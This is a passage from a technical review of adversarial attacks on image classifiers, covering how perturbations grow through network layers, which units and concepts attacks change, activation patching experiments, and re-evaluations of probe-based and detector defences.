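Steinberg and Munro (2022), in *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks*, trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet152, on CIFAR-10. They measured the distance between clean and attacked activations at ten points between the pixels and the final label. Because layers differ in scale, they divided each distance by the average distance between two test images at the same point. A value of 1 means that the attack moved the activations as far as replacing the image with another one would on average.

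The experiments used three untargeted attacks: a single-step and an iterated sign attack, both with an L-infinity budget of 3/255, and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. With all three, the deviation mostly grew with depth, apart from a dip at the logits. The L2 attack changed the intermediate activations least, and its deviation jumped noticeably only at the end, between the probabilities and the label, as one would expect of an attack that stops at the decision boundary. Its perturbations were so slight that rounding the images to whole brightness levels would have undone most of them. PGD that uses its whole L2 budget would presumably change the intermediate activations more.

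Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, divided the L2 length of the change in each layer's activations by the L2 length of the clean activations. Under untargeted L-infinity PGD with a budget of 8/255, this ratio grew steeply through the layers of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network but remained limited in an adversarially trained one. The gap between the two networks' ratios widened fastest in the early layers and more slowly after that.

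Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether attacked images produce the same kinds of activation as clean ones. They ran 1,000 images through a ResNet-50, took activation vectors at random positions, and plotted them in two dimensions. After the first of four blocks, the clean and attacked vectors already had visibly different distributions, and after the fourth they hardly overlapped. They conclude that attacks on ordinary networks create combinations of features that clean images never produce, rather than making one class's features look like another's. All their attacks were L-infinity and untargeted.

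The plots use t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together but distorts larger distances. The plots therefore show that the two groups are distinguishable, but not how far apart they are. Two other dimensionality reduction methods gave consistent results.

More recent measurements suggest that the growth is uneven. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) tested four convolutional networks on each of three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet), using several attacks, including untargeted PGD, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They compared the change at each stage with the change at the previous stage. In 87.5 per cent of attacked images, at least one stage enlarged the change beyond a threshold based on ordinary cropping, flipping or noise, compared with 3.6 per cent of images altered only in those harmless ways. On average, the largest jump made up 70 per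 cent of the total.

Where that jump occurs depends on the network and the data. In all four CIFAR-10 networks, it most often came at the last step, from the final features to the logits, which fits the probe results. In the ResNets for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it came two or three steps earlier, between the third and fourth of the four main blocks. In the two VGG networks for ImageNet, which have a simpler convolutional design, it came in the first block. So the finding that the decisive change happens at the end may not hold outside CIFAR-10.

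Some of this may come from how Yun and colleagues measure change. They divide the squared length of the change by the number of activations at that stage. A ResNet-18 passes 512 features to its last layer, which outputs ten logits on CIFAR-10, so a change that keeps the same length through that layer is measured as growing about 51-fold. With ImageNet's 1,000 logits, it would be measured as shrinking by about half.

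Vision transformers show a similar build-up. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) attacked a 12-layer transformer by making its representation of one image match that of an image from another class. Their method has no fixed budget. In their experiments it ran for up to 2,000 steps, and its stopping rule included a limit of 36 on the L2 distance between the images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this limit is twelve times the usual ImageNet budget. In layers 0 to 2, the vector the network uses for its final classification stayed close to its clean value. It drifted away through layers 3 to 8, then moved sharply towards the target in layers 9 to 11.

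They also scored each unit's importance as its activation times its gradient, summed over the image patches. They called a unit adversarial if it ranked in the top p per cent for the attacked image but not for the clean one. Few units qualified in the early layers. The share reached 30 to 40 per cent in the middle layers for p of 1 per cent or more. In the late layers it reached 60 to 70 per cent for p of 2 per cent, then dropped sharply at the end.

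Only 2 per cent of the units can be in the top 2 per cent for any one patch, so these percentages must describe either the share of the list that is new or a count pooled over many patches. A unit may also become important while changing very little, because its gradient depends on how later layers use its output.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) counts features instead of units, using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. In a ResNet18, PGD raised the number of active features to between 1.1 and 1.4 times the number for clean images in the early and middle layers, and to 2.8 times in the last block. This pattern depends on the attack as well as on the network. The single-step sign attack raised the number to about 1.3 times the clean level in the early layers and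 hardly raised it in the last block.

### Where a remedy works

The evidence that the early layers matter comes mainly from retraining experiments. Siddiqui and Breuel reset some blocks of ordinary networks to random weights and retrained only those blocks on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, retraining the early blocks made the network robust, while retraining the late ones did not. In a ResNet-18, the gains levelled off after the first seven layers. Retraining the first two blocks of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness but barely affected its clean accuracy. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the middle blocks mattered as well.

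A year later, Bakiskan and colleagues got similar results by moving the dividing line one layer at a time. In their CIFAR-10 ResNet, the cross-entropy loss under attack was 38.1 after ordinary training and 1.6 after adversarial training. When they kept only the first five convolutional layers of the adversarially trained network and retrained the rest on clean images, the loss was 19.8. Accuracy under attack hardly improved, so those five layers made the network less confident in its errors but prevented few of them. They also tried the reverse, freezing ordinarily trained early layers and adversarially training the rest. Once the frozen layers extended as far as the third of the four blocks, the network's accuracy was no better than chance. They ran each experiment only once, but the trend is consistent across many dividing lines.

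*DeepProv* (2025) reports a similar result for a mixed set of models, not all of them image classifiers. It repairs the models by adjusting selected activations, without retraining. Repairing a single layer gave on average about 85 per cent of the improvement from repairing all of them, and the early layers gave the largest gains.

### How one attack can look both early and late

The probes show which class can be read from a layer's activations, the distances show how far those activations have moved, and the retraining experiments show where changing the weights helps. A small calculation shows how these results can differ for the same attack.

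Suppose each layer has one value for the original class and one for the target class. At the first layer, the clean image gives 10 and 0, and the attack changes them to 10 and 0.5. Each of the five later layers keeps the first value the same and doubles the second. A probe at each layer converts the two values into probabilities with softmax.

| Layer | Original class | Target class | Shift as a share of the clean activation | Target's probability |
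|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 20% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 12% |
| 6 | 10 | 16 | 160% | 99.8% |

The disturbance is present from the start and doubles at every step, but the target's probability stays close to zero through four layers and then jumps, much as in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's network. The last doubling adds 8 of the final 16, so on a linear scale steady doubling looks as if it happens mostly at the end.

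The attack depends on the direction of the shift. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives the general limit for a network whose nonlinear function sets negative values to zero:

‖**δ**⁽ˡ⁾‖₂ ≤ σ_max(**W**⁽ˡ⁾) · ‖**δ**⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾‖₂,

where **δ**⁽ˡ⁾ is the change in activations at layer l, **W**⁽ˡ⁾ is the layer's weight matrix, and σ_max is its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. In the example σ_max is 2, so five layers can turn a shift of 0.5 into at most 0.5 × 2⁵ = 16. The attack reaches this limit because its shift lies exactly along the direction that the weights stretch. If the layers had 512 values each, a random shift of the same length would put only about 0.022 in that direction, and five doublings would make that 0.7. PGD finds the better direction because the backward pass multiplies by the same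 weights in reverse order.

The same reasoning gives one possible cause of partial transfer. Suppose another network also has five doubling layers, but the direction it doubles lies at 60 degrees to the shift. Only half of the shift, 0.25, counts towards the target, and it grows to 8. The target's probability rises to 12 per cent, which is not enough to change the label.

In this example, halving the first shift would preserve the decision just as well as stopping the last layer from doubling it. In a real network, however, the attacker can compute a new perturbation after the repair, with thousands of directions to choose from. Retrained early layers can shrink the disturbance before it spreads, whereas retrained late layers must handle everything that ordinary early layers still amplify. Bakiskan and colleagues explain their failed runs in essentially this way, saying that the disturbance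 had grown so much in the ordinary layers that the later ones could not learn from their input.

The late layers also amplify the disturbance, so the early layers are not the only cause of its growth. Retraining identifies layers where a change reduces this growth, but those layers need not be the ones that cause it.

### The defence built on the probe result

If the middle layers still carry enough information to identify the dog, a classifier could use them. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a defence on this idea. They stacked copies of each image at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, and added random noise and small shifts. They fine-tuned a ResNet152 to classify the stack, then used a rule called CrossMax to combine the predictions of probes at many layers.

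CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, so that no layer can dominate the result just by producing large logits. For each class, it then subtracts the highest score across layers from that class's score in every layer, and takes the third-highest result. An attacker therefore gains little by making one layer extremely confident in the target class. The method was inspired by the Vickrey auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid.

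In 2024 they reported that an ensemble of three such models, built without adversarial training, was about 72 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The best CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench at the time was 42.67 per cent accurate.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) soon overturned this result in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They trained a single model with the published code and found severe gradient masking. Plots of the loss around an image were full of spikes, mostly from the random noise, and CrossMax also hid useful gradients. They then rebuilt the model's last layer so that a successful perturbation was certain to exist near every image, but the original evaluation found one in only 60 per cent of cases.

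Their own attack used the same budget and was untargeted. They computed it on a copy of the model that averaged the layers' predictions instead of using CrossMax, then tried the images on the full defence. They also averaged the gradient over many random versions of the input, which smooths out the spikes. On 100 test images, accuracy fell as follows:

| Attack, each row from the third adding to the one before | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
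|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, as in the original tests | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random inputs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging, another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this with a second attack, based on Auto-PGD, brought the figures down to 10.9 and 13.6 per cent.

The first version of the evaluation, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), reported even lower accuracies of 4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 1 per cent on CIFAR-100, but its code had a bug. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the permitted distance in each round from the previous round's result, not from the clean image, so the perturbations could reach 160/255. Zhang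 and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version. Fort also reported a preliminary accuracy above 20 per cent on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model that used all 54 probed layers. The best version of the defence may therefore be somewhat better than the one they broke, though an accuracy just above 20 per cent would still be well below the original claim.

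A detector that Yun and colleagues built from inconsistencies between layers had a similar weakness. It works well against attackers who don't know about it. But when they added the detector's score to the attack's objective, the detector alone stopped only 21 to 23 per cent of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. These attacks were again untargeted, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The attacker's two goals did conflict, since the gradient for fooling the classifier and the gradient for evading the detector's check on the intermediate layers pointed in largely opposite directions, with a median cosine of −0.76.

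The re-evaluation refutes both the claimed strength of the defence and the broader idea that the intermediate layers are robust in themselves. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's data already counted against that idea, since accuracy fell to zero at whichever layer they attacked. But the probe measurement on the ordinary ResNet152 remains valid. Zhang and colleagues attacked a model whose answer depends on its intermediate layers, so the objective of their attack rewarded corrupting those layers, whereas the objective of an ordinary targeted attack does not. A probe cannot show whether the evidence for the original class that survives in the middle layers still affects the output. Testing that requires changing the activations, for example by copying them between the clean and attacked runs.

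## Which units and concepts the attack changes

Probes and distances measure how far an attack moves a layer's activations, but not what those activations represent. When an attack makes a classifier label a photograph of a ski resort "bedroom", the last layers may contain the activations normally seen with beds, or only a change that matches no recognizable concept but happens to raise the bedroom logit. The difference matters for transfer because another network trained on similar photographs probably also has activations for beds.

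Researchers give names to parts of the network. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" for any such part, whether a single neuron, a channel, a direction in activation space, or a feature found by a sparse autoencoder. In most of the experiments below, a unit is a channel.

### Matching units to objects

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as ski resorts and runways. For each channel, they marked the places in a large set of photographs where its activation was in its top 1 per cent. A separate segmentation network marked where each of 1,825 concepts appeared, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. They then scored each pairing of a unit with a concept by its intersection over union,

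IoU = (area with both marks) / (area with at least one mark),

and named the unit after the concept with the highest score. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit responded to aeroplanes, although "aeroplane" was not among the scene labels. On ImageNet photographs, a simple threshold on that unit separated airliners and warplanes from everything else with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

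The units match their concepts less closely than their names suggest. The aeroplane unit had an IoU of 9 per cent, which means that the two marked areas, if equally large, share only about a sixth of their area. The published list of matches includes any unit with an IoU above 4 per cent. Some of the mismatch comes from errors in the segmentation network and from the coarse 14 by 14 grid on which these units operate.

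Bau and colleagues also measured which units each class depends on by setting units to zero and testing how well the network could tell that class from all the others. For ski resorts, the four most important units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four reduced accuracy from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When they kept only those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy was still 77.7 per cent.

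### From ski resort to bedroom

They then attacked a photograph of a ski resort, with "bedroom" as the target class. They used Carlini and Wagner's method but don't state the norm or the size of the perturbation. The attack lowered the peak activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units. It raised the activations of units that respond to beds, people's heads and sofas, in places where the photograph contains none of these. Across 1,000 images attacked towards various targets, the units whose peak activations changed most were those most important to the original and target classes.

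The attack caused the largest changes in the few units that the network uses most for the two classes. This was partly to be expected, because an attack that raises a class's logit has to act through the units on which that logit depends. But it could have done so by changing hundreds of units by similar small amounts.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, had already found a similar pattern in a ResNet-152, using Mądry and colleagues' untargeted PGD attack. The units that changed most also tended to match a named concept better than randomly chosen units did, especially in the deeper layers. When the label changed from "table lamp" to "studio couch", lamp units near the output responded less and sofa units more. A unit for the colour orange in an early layer also responded less. When "airliner" became "seashore", however,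 the response to blue persisted, because both sky and sea are blue.

Properties shared by both classes survive the attack because a feature that adds equally to both classes' logits does not affect the margin, so changing that feature does not help the attack.

In a small demonstration from 2024, researchers built a classifier for 36 kinds of fruit and vegetable on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They trained linear probes on its layers for simple concepts such as "yellow", "sphere" and "ovaloid". Their targeted attacks took repeated steps along the sign of the gradient, under an L-infinity budget of 3 (no unit was given). As an attack changed the classification of a lemon to "tomato", the output of the last layer's "ovaloid" probe fell and that of its "sphere" probe rose, while the outputs of the "sphere" probes on layers 0 and 6 did not change. When the target was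 "banana", the output of the "yellow" probe did not change.

This evidence is weak because it comes from a few individual images, and the researchers were not confident that the probes measured the intended concepts. With only 36 classes, a "sphere" probe can do well by recognising tomatoes and a few other round fruits, and the rise in its output would then only reflect the change in the predicted label.

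Xu and colleagues also tested which parts of an image's perturbation suppressed the original class and which promoted the target. They divided attacked images into squares of 13 by 13 pixels and removed the perturbation from one square at a time. They classed a square's perturbation as suppressing the original class if removing it mainly restored that class's logit, and as promoting the target if removing it mainly lowered the target's logit. In a targeted Carlini and Wagner attack that changed a badger's classification to "computer", most squares promoted the target. In another example, they confined an attack from "flatworm" to "knot" to the region that mattered most for recognising the flatworm. The largest L2 distortion then rose from 0.25 to 1.2, so erasing the evidence for the original class was an inefficient way to reach a particular target.

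### Attacks that succeed and attacks that fail

Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, linked units directly to classes without first naming objects. They ranked the units in two ways. The first removes a unit and measures how far the class's logit falls. The second uses CLIP to score how well each training image fits the class's name, then compares those scores with the unit's activations. They replaced peak activations with averages because a few unusual images can produce a high peak. They also included attacks that failed.

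The table gives the average percentage change in the units most important to each class for five robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks under a 50-step untargeted L-infinity PGD attack. The networks are named after their training methods.

| Network | Success: original class | Success: class reported | Failure: original class | Failure: other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | −17.8 | +15.8 | −51.0 | −19.9 |
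| NuAT | −62.7 | +56.9 | −84.8 | −6.6 |
| OAAT | −21.5 | +20.3 | −52.4 | −14.4 |
| DAJAT | −44.8 | +46.6 | −39.8 | +5.1 |
| TRADES-AWP | −19.8 | +23.3 | −13.4 | +13.4 |
| Average | −33.3 | +32.6 | −48.3 | −4.5 |

In successful attacks, the original class's units fell by about as much as the reported class's units rose, and all other units changed on average by less than 0.3 per cent. In failed attacks, the original class's units also fell, and in three of the five networks they fell much further than in successful attacks. A loss of evidence for the original class is therefore not enough to change the label, because another class also has to gain evidence.

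Kulkarni and Weng describe failed attacks as lowering the activations of all units. That holds for the averages, but in two of the networks the activations of the other classes' units rose. The last column also averages over nine classes, which can hide a rise in one of them. If activations rose by 30 per cent in one class's units and fell by 8.8 per cent in those of the other eight, the average change would still be about −4.5 per cent. A failed attack may therefore have pushed towards one class, as a successful attack does, but not far enough. The successful and failed attacks also involve different images, and the images that withstood attack may have had stronger evidence for their original class.

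Their defence tests whether blocking the rise helps. The network first guesses a class from a slightly noisy copy of the image, then classifies the image again using mainly the 50 units most important to that class. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, this raised accuracy under the strongest combination of nine attacks by 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points. Keeping 50 random units gave almost no gain, so the ranking does identify units that matter under attack. The gain is small at least partly because the network keeps the wrong class's units if the attack has already corrupted the first guess.

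### The change as a sum of components

Concepts may correspond to directions in activation space rather than to single channels, since Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random combinations of units seemed as meaningful as individual units. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues therefore looked for the directions along which an attack moves the activations in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024).

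The experiments used five convolutional ImageNet networks and 50 images from each of eight classes: four kinds of vehicle, two animals and two fruits. Each class served as the target for all the others. Of the three targeted attacks, PGD and a similar iterated sign attack used the L-infinity norm, while Carlini and Wagner's normally minimises the L2 norm. The experiments also included visible patches, pasted onto images and designed to make networks classify them as "banana".

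The decomposition starts from the difference between the attacked and clean activations at a deep layer. At each position in the image, this difference is a list of numbers, one for each channel. Stacking the lists from all positions and images gives a matrix **A**, which they approximate as

**A** ≈ **W** **M**.

Each row of **M** is a component, a fixed pattern of change across the channels, and **W** records how much of each component is present at each position. Mikriukov and colleagues computed **M** in two ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions that account for as much of the variance as possible. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative entries in **W** or **M**, so components can only be added together, which usually makes them easier to interpret. NMF can't represent decreases, so they set all negative changes to zero before applying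 it.

In a PCA, the change was concentrated, though less than the paper's phrase "few meaningful directions" suggests. In ResNet50 under PGD, about 55 of 2,048 directions accounted for half of the variance, but covering 90 per cent took about 485. In the smaller ResNet18, the figures were about 59 and 298 of 512. The paper reports these figures only for attacks, so it is unclear whether harmless changes such as random noise would be any less concentrated.

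Using NMF, they extracted three components for each attack and added each one separately to the clean activations, in the same amount as in the attack. One or two of the three typically raised the target's probability and lowered the original class's, though more slowly than the full change did. The rest often supported the original class. The part of the change that produces the new label is therefore simpler than the whole change, much of which contributes little to that label.

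They then compared components from different attacks by cosine similarity. For ResNet50 with "taxi" as the target, seven original classes, three attack methods and three components per attack gave 63 components. These formed two large groups of about 20 and several small groups of about three. There are 21 combinations of original class and method, which suggests that nearly every attack contributed one component to each large group. Each small group would then contain similar components from the three methods for one original class. The large groups included components from attacks on vehicles, animals and fruit. Other targets and networks gave at least one such group.

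Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that the components depend on the target and hardly at all on the method or the original class. However, setting the decreases to zero favours this conclusion, because the original class would show most clearly in the decreases. Suppose a layer has five channels, for snow, mountains, sea, beds and sofas. An attack that turns a ski resort into a bedroom changes them by (−3, −2, 0, 4, 2), and one that turns a beach into a bedroom changes them by (0, 0, −4, 4, 2). The cosine between the two changes is 0.58. If the negative entries are set to zero, both changes become (0, 0, 0, 4, 2), and the cosine is 1.

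Non-negative vectors tend to point in similar directions even when they are unrelated. Two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1, for example, have a cosine of about 0.75, so the grouping is better evidence than the size of any one cosine. Each comparison also kept the target fixed, so it shows that components for "taxi" resemble one another, but not how far they differ from components for "zebra". The safest conclusion is that different attacks on one network raise a partly shared set of activations when they have the same target. These comparisons don't show whether a second network has the same directions, which cross-model transfer depends on.

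### What a "bed" unit responds to

These results suggest that the attack inserts the target class's features into the network's activations. But the units were named for what they respond to in natural images, and a unit named for beds may respond to something else in an attacked image.

In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017), Dong, Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 at once. They made ten attacked versions of each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, one targeting each of the ten classes that the networks considered least likely. The attack penalised the L2 distance instead of limiting it to a fixed budget. For each unit, they then compared the 1 per cent of clean images and the 1 per cent of attacked images that activated it most.

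One VGG-16 unit responded to birds' heads in clean photographs. The attacked images that activated it most showed all kinds of objects, and the network misclassified most of them as birds. Attacked images of real birds did not activate it strongly. Dong and colleagues measured this effect across all the convolutional layers by comparing the clean images that most activated each unit with the attacked images that most activated it. When a unit seemed to represent a more specific concept, the true classes of its attacked images were less similar to the classes of its clean images, and their target classes were more similar.

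From this they concluded that such units don't truly detect objects, but respond to patches that help tell the classes apart. Bau and colleagues described much the same behaviour, but said that the attack makes the network detect beds that aren't there. The two accounts differ only on whether to call this detection. In either case, the later layers receive the activations that a bed would normally produce. We can't tell from the unit's name whether the perturbation contains a faint pattern that real beds also have, or one that activates the unit for reasons peculiar to this network. There is reason to expect transfer only if real beds have the pattern too.

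The link to the target class was also partly guaranteed because the images had been made to fool the same three networks. A unit that strongly supports "bird" will usually be active when the network classifies an image as a bird. The result is more surprising for units further from the output, where the probes described earlier still identified the original class.

Later work gives further reason to treat the names with caution. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations* (2023), Srivastava added slight noise to the images that Bau and colleagues' method uses to name units. In a VGG-16 scene classifier, the noise changed the names of up to 42 per cent of the units in the last convolutional layer.

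An attack can change a concept's activation without changing the object in the image, even in a network trained on named concepts. Some classifiers first predict a set of human-chosen concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then derive the label from them. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes attacks on these models that erase a concept, introduce one or swap several without changing the predicted label.

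Recent measurements also show that attacks don't always cleanly replace the original class's concepts with those of the new class. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) compares the strength of concepts in CIFAR-10 images before and after a single-step sign attack that caused aeroplanes to be classified as birds. The concept "airplane" changed only slightly, although attention to it clearly weakened in two example images.

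Even where the target's features appear, the attacked image does not become a typical member of the target class. Dong and colleagues compared activations in the last convolutional layer and found that attacked images were 1.07 to 1.34 times as far from clean images of their original class as those clean images were from one another, depending on the network. Their distance from clean images of the target class was 0.73 to 0.80 times the usual distance between the two classes. The attacked images had moved towards the target class, but these ratios aren't enough to determine whether they had reached it.

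Attacked images tend to produce activations that are unusual for the class the network reports. Dong and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each class's activations on training images, then measured how probable an image's activations were for the class the network reported. In a random pair of one attacked and one clean image, the attacked image's activations are less probable in about 82 per cent of cases for AlexNet, 85 per cent for VGG-16 and 93 per cent for ResNet-18. This fits Siddiqui and Breuel's finding that attacks create combinations of features that clean images never produce.

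An attack may do more than exchange one class's features for another's. *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier tool, Bluff, which sorts units into those active for the original class, for the target class, for both, and for attacked images alone. Mikriukov and colleagues found a possible example of the last kind in ResNet18. When an iterated sign attack made the network classify fire trucks as taxis, the windscreen component survived in altered form, but a new component also appeared that they could not connect with anything recognisable in the images.

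## What happens when activations are copied between the clean and attacked image

A unit's activation can change a lot when an image changes and still have little effect on the network's output. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) gives an example from a network that reconstructs images covered in speckle, a grainy kind of noise. 36 of its neurons responded selectively to the speckle, but restoring their clean values did not improve the reconstruction.

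The same doubt applies to the snow and bed units whose activations an attack lowers or raises. To find out which changes matter, researchers copy activations from one run of the classifier into another and measure how the logits change.

### Copying in two directions

Copying attacked activations into the clean run tests which of them are enough to break the decision, and copying clean activations into the attacked run tests which are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call these procedures noising and denoising in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide written mainly for work on language models. They stress that the two can give very different answers about the same network.

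An experimenter could also set the chosen activations to zero or to their average. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives a common objection, that zeros and averages take the network too far from any state it could really be in. Copied values at least come from a real image. Copying works well with attacked images because they differ from their clean versions only by the perturbation, so any effect of a copy must come from what the attack changed. For the same reason, copying can't detect units that the decision depends on but the attack doesn't change.

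Coppola and Lee write the copying step for a convolutional layer as

**h**_Φ = **m** · **h** + (1 − **m**) · **h**′,

where **h** and **h**′ are the layer's clean and attacked activations and Φ is the set of channels to swap. The mask **m** is 0 for the channels in Φ and 1 for all the others. The remaining layers turn **h**_Φ into new logits. Coppola and Lee score the result in two ways: by the Euclidean distance between the new logits and the clean ones, and by the fall in accuracy. They use only images that the network classifies correctly, so accuracy starts at 100 per cent.

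For copies in the restoring direction, the formula for the patch effect is

patch effect = (d_copied − d_attacked) / (d_clean − d_attacked),

where d is the original class's logit minus the target's, which is the margin with its sign reversed. The score usually lies between 0 and 1 but can fall outside this range, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. If d is 2 on the clean image, −2 on the attacked image and 3 after copying, the patch effect is 1.25. *Where To Look?* (2026) applies the same formula to the image half of a model that matches pictures with text, but it spoils the pictures with random noise instead of an attack.

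### When the contributions simply add up

In a toy example, a layer of four units feeds directly into the logits, and the margin of the target class over the original class is the sum of the four activations weighted by (2, 1, −1, −2). The clean image gives activations (0.5, 1, 1, 1.5) and the attacked image gives (1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 1), so the margin rises from −2 to +2.

| Unit | Weight | Clean | Attacked | Rise in margin | Margin with this attacked value in the clean run | Margin with this clean value in the attacked run |
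|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Unit 1 accounts for half of the total change of 4, so its patch effect is (0 − (−2)) / (2 − (−2)) = 0.5. Unit 4 has a patch effect of 0.25, and units 2 and 3 have 0.125 each. The four values add up to 1, and each unit's share is the same whether activations are copied from the clean image to the attacked one or the reverse. Units 3 and 4 move by the same distance, but unit 4 has twice the effect because its weight is twice as large, so the distance a unit moves is a poor guide to its effect.

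Copying any single unit does not change the label in either direction, since unit 1 only produces a tie. An experimenter who recorded only labels would conclude that none of the four units matters. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that any score with a threshold can hide a real contribution, or attribute the whole effect to whichever unit happens to push the result past the threshold. They prefer the logit difference, which measures partial effects.

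Partial transfer is the normal result in this example. The decision is a sum and the attack shifts several of its terms, so each copy moves the margin only part of the way.

### Three channels that break a classifier

Coppola and Lee (2024) swapped channels at the first convolutional layer of three networks. They used untargeted Auto-PGD under an L-infinity budget, and the attack alone reduced the accuracy of all three networks to zero.

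| Images | Network | Channels in the layer | Accuracy on clean images | L-infinity budget | Largest damage reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST | small convolutional network | 16 | 98.92% | 0.30 | over 70 points with 7 channels |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 16 | 92.27% | 8/255 | 98 points with 3 channels |
| Imagenette, ten classes from ImageNet | EfficientNetV2 | 32 | 96.07% | 8/255 | over 50 points with 4 channels |

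In the CIFAR-10 experiment, there were 560 ways to choose three of the 16 channels. Copying most of these triples from the attacked image had little effect on accuracy, but the worst one made the network misclassify 98 per cent of the images, even though the other 13 channels kept their clean values. The harmless triples serve as a control because they also mix clean and attacked channels, so mixing alone does not break the network.

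Swapping a single channel reduced accuracy by at most 19 points, so swapping three would reduce it by at most 57 if their effects on accuracy added up. The worst triple reduced it by far more. Effects that simply add in the logits can also produce this pattern, because a prediction changes only when the margin crosses zero, so the larger drop doesn't establish that the channels interact. If the clean margin in the four-unit example were −1.9 instead of −2, with the same rises, swapping unit 2, 3 or 4 alone would not change the prediction, but swapping all three would.

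The channels that did the most damage when swapped alone also did the most in combinations of three, and the ranking stayed fairly stable as Coppola and Lee swapped more channels. With seven of the 16 channels swapped, most combinations on CIFAR-10 did serious damage, though a few did almost none. On Imagenette they stopped at four channels because the number of combinations grows so quickly, so swapping more channels might do more damage.

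Coppola and Lee also asked why some channels are more vulnerable than others. They found that the more damaging channels tended to have filters with a larger L2 norm, and suggest that larger weights amplify the perturbation more. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the plots, because each channel appears once for every number of swapped channels from 1 to 15, so 16 channels can look like 240 observations.

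The explanation also has a difficulty, because a ResNet normally divides each channel by its typical spread right after the first convolution, which cancels the effect of larger weights. The rescaling preserves only the size of the disturbance relative to the channel's ordinary activations. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values 0.50 and 0.51. A filter with weights (5, −5) gives −0.05, and an attack that raises one pixel and lowers the other by 8/255 changes this by 0.31, six times the clean value. With weights (0.5, 0.5), the filter gives 0.505, and the same budget can change it by only about 0.03. Filters that compare neighbouring pixels may be vulnerable for this reason, and if they also tend to have large weights, that would explain the correlation.

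### The same channels under an L2 attack

Coppola and Lee repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with two other attacks. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack reduced accuracy to 0.37 per cent, and HopSkipJump, which uses only the network's outputs, reduced it to 1.86 per cent. With both attacks, accuracy fell sharply only when they swapped almost all of the 16 channels. But the effects of the swaps on the logits were highly correlated across all three attacks, so the same combinations of channels were the most vulnerable.

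Coppola and Lee conclude that the other two attacks spread their disturbance over more channels. A simpler explanation is that the attacks differ in strength. Carlini and Wagner's method and HopSkipJump both end just past the decision boundary, unlike Auto-PGD. In the four-unit example, the full attack raises the margin by 4, and unit 1 with any one other unit is enough to change the label. If the attack stopped as soon as the margin reached 0.1, every rise would shrink to 52.5 per cent of its size. Leaving out even unit 2 would then lower the margin by 0.26, to −0.16, so the attack would need all four units. Each unit's share of the total rise is the same in both cases, which would explain why the rankings agree although the number of channels needed is so different.

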